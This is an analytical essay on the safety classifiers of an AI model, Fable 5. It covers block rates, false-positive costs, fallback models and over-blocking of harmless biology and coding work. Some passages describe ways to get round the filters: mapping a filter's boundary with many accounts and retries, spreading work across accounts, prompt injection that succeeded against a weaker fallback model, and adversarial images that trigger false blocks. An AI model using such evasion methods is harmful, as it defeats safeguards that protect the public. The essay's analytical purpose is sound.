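A company can also answer a suspicious request normally and review it later, as Anthropic already does for some misuse of Fable 5. Nothing immediately shows the user that the request was flagged, and nobody receives a deliberately bad answer. Delayed review seems well suited to rival AI development, which requires months of help from the model. But the company has to store conversations, which some users won't accept. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic's 30-day retention rule would have exposed its private questions.

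A company can tell users they were blocked and still slow attempts to map the filter's boundary by limiting retries. Almost any limit would allow ten tries, but real requests vary in far more ways than a single ranking can capture. Red teamers made about 198,000 attempts to find one serious weakness in Anthropic's precise weapons filter. At 20 attempts a day, one account would need about 27 years to make that many, but 1,000 accounts would need only ten days. How well a limit works therefore depends on how well the company controls new accounts. Gray Swan's contests on Fable 5's safeguards made retries harder and produced few successes, but there was no parallel contest without the restrictions, so the effect of the restrictions is unknown.

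An attacker learns less from action against a whole account than from a block, because a suspension doesn't show which request crossed the line. Anthropic already acts against accounts for other suspected misuse, and this might also have worked against rival developers. If fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations accounted for the affected traffic, Anthropic could have asked them what they were doing before it weakened any answers. But a foreign developer could respond by spreading its work over many accounts, which is the kind of evasion the hidden safeguard was meant to defeat.

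A company could also tell users that it blocked a request without saying why. This does little to protect the boundary, because attackers still learn which wordings fail. It mainly hides which classifier triggered, so an attacker facing several filters has to work out which one to get around. Fable 5's notices could already be vague. Evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, found that the system flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology". Vague notices make it harder for honest users to reword a request or report the mistake.

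The essay on the silent safeguards quotes another proposal, which Fable 5 wrote when the author asked it about the policy. Verified users with legitimate purposes would be told about each intervention, and others would know only that the policy existed. Trusted testers and safety researchers could then rely on their results, while attackers would get no signal. But an ordinary developer like Ready would be no better off unless he also qualified, and an attacker who gained access to a verified account could find out which requests trigger an intervention and share that with others.

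## What wrongly blocked requests cost

Fable 5's blocks are visible, so outsiders could count them, and they found a great many on harmless questions. Misuse is so rare that even an excellent filter's blocks will mostly fall on harmless requests, so these wrong blocks alone don't prove the filter was bad.

### Why most blocks are mistakes

Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a model, 100 of them harmful, and the classifier blocks 98 of the 100. If it also blocks 0.05 percent of the harmless conversations, or about 5,000, only 98 of its roughly 5,100 blocks are correct, which is about 2 percent. If it blocks 5 percent of the harmless conversations, or about 500,000, about 0.02 percent of its blocks are correct.

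These percentages depend heavily on how common misuse is. If 10,000 of the 10 million conversations were harmful, the first classifier would block 9,800 of them and still block about 5,000 harmless ones. About two-thirds of its blocks would then be correct, even though the classifier itself was unchanged.

It is more useful to compare the cost of the mistakes with the harm the filter prevents, as the rule *c* / (*c* + *H*) does for a single request. If a wrongful block costs a user $1, the filter with a 5 percent false-positive rate costs users about $500,000 in total and stops 98 harmful conversations, or about $5,100 per conversation stopped. If the average harmful conversation would do more than $5,100 of damage, the filter is worth having, even though 99.98 percent of its blocks are mistakes.

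The broader filter might still be the wrong choice. A company should count only what the broader filter adds over the narrower one. If both catch 98 harmful conversations, the extra 495,000 wrongful blocks don't stop any more of them. But if attackers disguise their requests and the narrower filter catches only 50 while the broader one still catches 98, the extra blocks stop 48 more harmful conversations at about $10,300 each. Besides the false-positive rates, the company needs to know how many disguised requests only the broader filter would catch, and that number is still missing for Fable 5.

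### How often Fable 5 blocked requests

In its launch post, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, based on early data. This figure includes both justified and mistaken blocks. It also counts sessions, which may contain many requests. If each session has 20 requests and each request has a 0.25 percent chance of triggering a filter, about 5 percent of sessions will contain a block.

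Some press coverage also gave a figure of 8 percent, which is the share of tasks that went to Opus 4.8 in benchmark tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, ran those tests before the launch. The Decoder reported the figure alongside Anthropic's number, but the two measure different things. Artificial Analysis's results and those collected in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* vary greatly by subject.

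| Test of Fable 5 | What it covers | Share blocked or sent to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | Professional work tasks | 2% |
| Intelligence Index | Ten tests combined | About 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 9% |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks | About 35% |
| Vals AI's tests | Biology and cybersecurity questions only | Nearly 100% |
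| ProgramBench | Programming | 100% |

The higher figures are consistent with Anthropic's average because benchmarks contain far more advanced science than ordinary conversations do. They show what the average would be for someone who spends all day on advanced science questions.

A small outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, used much easier material. Its 120 questions were the first 15 in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice academic test. Fable 5's filter blocked 43 of them. Opus 4.8 received the same questions in the same way and answered them all.

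| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked biology questions was about natural selection in giraffes. A blocked medicine question asked which of the senses detect chemicals.

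The overall rate of 36 percent depends on which subjects the testers chose, so it is not very informative. The differences between subjects are more informative, although 15 questions is a small sample. If the filter treated school biology and virology alike, chance would still produce a gap as large as 15 to 11 about one time in ten.

Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, so a classifier that stopped every school biology question was probably working as intended. The write-up nevertheless calls the blocks on biology, chemistry and medicine a misfire.

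Other blocks are harder to explain this way. Osmani's *Notes on Anthropic's Fable 5* lists requests that went to Opus during his first few weeks with the model. They included a calculator for clinical trial statistics, help with nicotine withdrawal, and code with a variable named "DNA". He also had trouble with requests about control theory, a branch of engineering that has little to do with biology. He suspected the government's review had pushed Anthropic to make the filters more sensitive. That may be true of the cybersecurity filter, which Anthropic tightened before Fable 5 returned in July, but the broad biology filter was in place from the first day.

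### Fewer blocks since August

The rates have fallen a good deal since then. Artificial Analysis found that fallback models wrote about 4 percent of the output on its Intelligence Index when it tested Fable 5.1 in September. The June figure was a share of tasks and this one is a share of tokens, so the rate did not necessarily halve. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports Anthropic's own estimate that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards produce 60 percent fewer false positives than before.

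Fable 5.2 then cut blocks by about another 55 percent (60 percent in cybersecurity and 40 percent in biology). Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's biology safeguards as they stood after the August update, so 100 biology fallbacks at launch would have become about 15 after that update and about 9 with Fable 5.2. If the latest cut reduced wrongful blocks by the same proportion as other blocks, 100 wrongful cybersecurity blocks on Fable 5 would have become 40 with Fable 5.1 and about 16 with Fable 5.2.

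These are relative changes, so we can't tell from them what share of sessions still contains a block. If the latest cut also applied to the 4 percent of output that fallback models wrote for Fable 5.1, that share would now be a little under 2 percent. This is only a rough guess, because Artificial Analysis and Anthropic measured different things.

### Who gets blocked

When an average of 5 percent of sessions contain a block, the problem can be trivial for most people and still make the product useless for a few. Suppose 10,000 people each have ten sessions, and 4,500 of the 100,000 sessions (4.5 percent) contain a block. If 400 of those people work in biology or medicine and 90 percent of their sessions contain a block, they account for 3,600 of the 4,500 blocked sessions. Everyone else has a block in fewer than 1 percent of sessions.

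User reports fit this pattern. Around the launch, Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that he had triggered the classifiers only by asking the model about its own system card, and that Opus 4.8 had handled those questions well. A biologist would have triggered the classifiers repeatedly during a normal day's work.

Much of the harm from wrongly blocked requests still falls on biologists, although trusted access helps those who can get it. The August update kept the blocks on fields such as virology and toxicology. Researchers in those fields may not have noticed the 85 percent fall in fallbacks, because it happened on other people's questions.

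**Clinicians** were affected less, and for a shorter time. At launch, a doctor asking for help with a diagnosis would have received an older model's answer, which was often good enough. The August update was meant to help clinicians further, but Anthropic published no separate figure for how often the filter still flags their requests, so outsiders can't tell.

**Security staff** could not use Fable 5 freely to secure a network, because its cybersecurity filter responds more to practical work than to textbook knowledge. The filter let through all 15 computer security questions in the multiple-choice test, so a student could still use the model to revise for an exam. But Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all of the cybersecurity questions Vals AI asked it.

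The stricter classifier introduced in July also affected ordinary programmers. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compared the model's scores before and after its suspension. On software engineering tasks, the score fell from about 65 percent to 54.8 percent. Almost all of the loss came from diagnosing faults from the records a running program produces, where the score fell from 69.7 percent to 50.3 percent. The score for connecting software components, the other half of the test, fell by only two points. Scores on professional services tasks hardly changed. The model solved 243 of 480 tasks, compared with 246 before.

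Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier. This is plausible because Anthropic had warned that the classifier would flag more harmless debugging. Defenders also do much of their work after an attack by diagnosing faults. Anthropic has since reduced this burden with Fable 5.1.

### What a capable fallback saves

The harm from these blocks depends on what users get instead of an answer from Fable. If the broad filter in the first example refused outright the 500,000 harmless conversations it blocks, and each user lost five minutes, the total loss would be about 42,000 hours. If a fallback model answered nine in ten of those users well enough that they lost no time, the total would drop to about 4,200 hours.

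Results on the science test GPQA Diamond show how much a fallback model can help when requests are blocked. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.2 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and 55.6 percent when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure. Opus 4.8 therefore correctly answered blocked questions that made up at least 37 percent of the test. Fable 5 ranked second with the fallback and 94th without it.

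On ProgramBench, the filter blocked every task, so users of Fable 5 never got an answer from Fable 5 itself. They lost only about five points, because the weaker model, Opus 4.8, was nearly as good. Mowshowitz gives scores of 84 to 93 percent for Mythos 5 and 79 to 88 percent for Opus 4.8.

The fallback for biology has also improved. Anthropic now sends blocked biology requests to Opus 5, which scored 63 on Artificial Analysis' index in September, compared with 62 for Fable 5. Someone blocked by Fable 5's biology filter therefore got a model that was at least as capable overall. But Anthropic chose Opus 5 partly because it is less capable in biology, so a drug designer may still lose a lot.

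The stricter filters also affect other technical work. Terminal-Bench 4.0 contains 66 tasks in areas such as physics simulation, mathematical proofs and speeding up programs on graphics chips. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent, and Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter filters, scored 55.8 percent. Anthropic's footnote attributes the gap to its cybersecurity safeguards, but paddo points out that none of the tasks is about cybersecurity.

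paddo treats these five points as the price of safety, but the figure is uncertain. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so if the errors are independent, a gap of five points could be partly luck. Anthropic also says that the gap came from an earlier and less precise version of the safeguards, so users of Fable 5.1 may lose less than the table suggests. Even with the blocks, it did better than Opus 5, which scored 52.3 percent.

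Sending blocked requests to a weaker fallback model also has drawbacks. The Decoder reported that requests sent to Opus 4.8 still counted toward the user's bill. The weaker model may be easier to trick. In one of Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, an automated attacker used prompt injection, planting instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. The filters sent 64 percent of the requests to a fallback model, which gave all the answers that did what the attacker wanted. There were none among the 2,826 answers from Fable 5.1 itself.

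That test used hostile material, so the filters triggered much more often than they would in normal work. The requests they diverted may also have contained the more effective attacks. In another test, where the model operated a computer, 8 of the 29 successful attacks did not involve a fallback. Still, a programmer whose harmless request triggers the filter could be less protected against such attacks. A better fallback model would reduce this risk too.

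### Interrupted tasks

A wrongful block does more harm in the middle of a long task than in a short conversation. If each step an AI agent takes has a 0.5 percent chance of triggering the filter, the chance of at least one interruption is about 22 percent for a 50-step task and about 63 percent for a 200-step task. This matters especially for Fable, because Anthropic advertises its ability to work on long, complex tasks.

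The effect of a block depends on how the developer has set up the system. In the outside test of 120 questions, which ran through Claude Code, a block produced an error instead of an answer. According to the write-up, one error can stop the whole session when several agents work together. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) also mentions users whose sessions stopped partway through harmless work. An agent left running overnight could stop after ten minutes, and the user might not find out until morning.

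When a classifier blocks a request, automatic fallback to another model lets the task continue. On Agents' Last Exam, tasks that switched to Opus 4.8 succeeded 17.6 percent of the time, compared with 22.8 percent for tasks that Fable 5 completed alone. The two groups contained different tasks, so the switch may not have caused the whole difference. If the switched tasks had stopped instead, none would have succeeded.

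Fallback doesn't work for every kind of task, though. In two other tests, one of operating a computer and one of automating office work, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a score of zero whenever the safeguards intervened. A company that wants to limit the damage from broad blocking needs to reduce the number of blocks and also make sure that long tasks can continue after one.

### Users who go elsewhere

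People who keep getting blocked may switch to another model. This could reduce safety if that model has weaker safeguards, because the original company can no longer watch for misuse or learn from their complaints. Defenders might also have to work with a less capable tool while attackers look for ways around the filter.

Many users can easily switch to another model. In September, Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 61, one point below Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol also rarely refuses harmless biology questions, so a frustrated biology teacher could have moved to it without giving up much. It has its own safeguards, and the main effect of this kind of switch is that Anthropic loses a customer.

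An open-weight model poses a bigger problem. Users can run it privately, with no company reviewing their conversations, and the leading open-weight model is far more likely to help with misuse. Harmless users who switch to it don't become dangerous, but attackers can switch too. If many defenders leave, the filter on the original model therefore protects the public from fewer attackers for each defender it still hinders.

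It isn't clear how many people have left Fable for this reason. Users have complained, but annoyed users often stay, especially if a good fallback gives them some answer without making them copy their work into another program. Security staff can also choose Opus 5, which has a looser filter, from the start, so they may be able to move to a less guarded model without leaving Anthropic.

### Blocks that strangers cause on purpose

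An attacker can also try to disrupt an AI service by making its filter block harmless users. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, demonstrated this with classifiers that check pictures and text together. They altered harmless pictures in ways people wouldn't notice, and the classifiers then flagged the pictures as violent or sexual. If someone found such a picture online and included it in an ordinary request, the service would block the request.

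The method worked 78 to 84 percent of the time on four classifiers. Shi and colleagues tested it with many different requests, because an attacker who puts a picture online can't know what people will ask about it. They suggest a rival company might do this to make a service seem unreliable.

Their figures probably overstate the danger to Fable 5. They assumed the attacker could inspect the classifier's internal workings, which is realistic for classifiers anyone can download but not for Anthropic's private ones. The study was also about images, while the disputes over Fable 5 have mostly been about text.

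Broad blocking may still make this kind of disruption easier. Material planted in a web page or file has to resemble weapons instructions to trigger a precise weapons filter. But an ordinary passage about cells might trigger a filter that blocks all of biology, and such a passage could be there without anyone intending harm.

A fallback limits what the saboteur can achieve, since the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. But people who have seen too many false alarms may still turn the filter off, which is the risk that worries Shi and colleagues most in the long run. Users of Fable 5 can't do that, but businesses that run their own classifiers can, and that would leave them unprotected against the rare harmful request.
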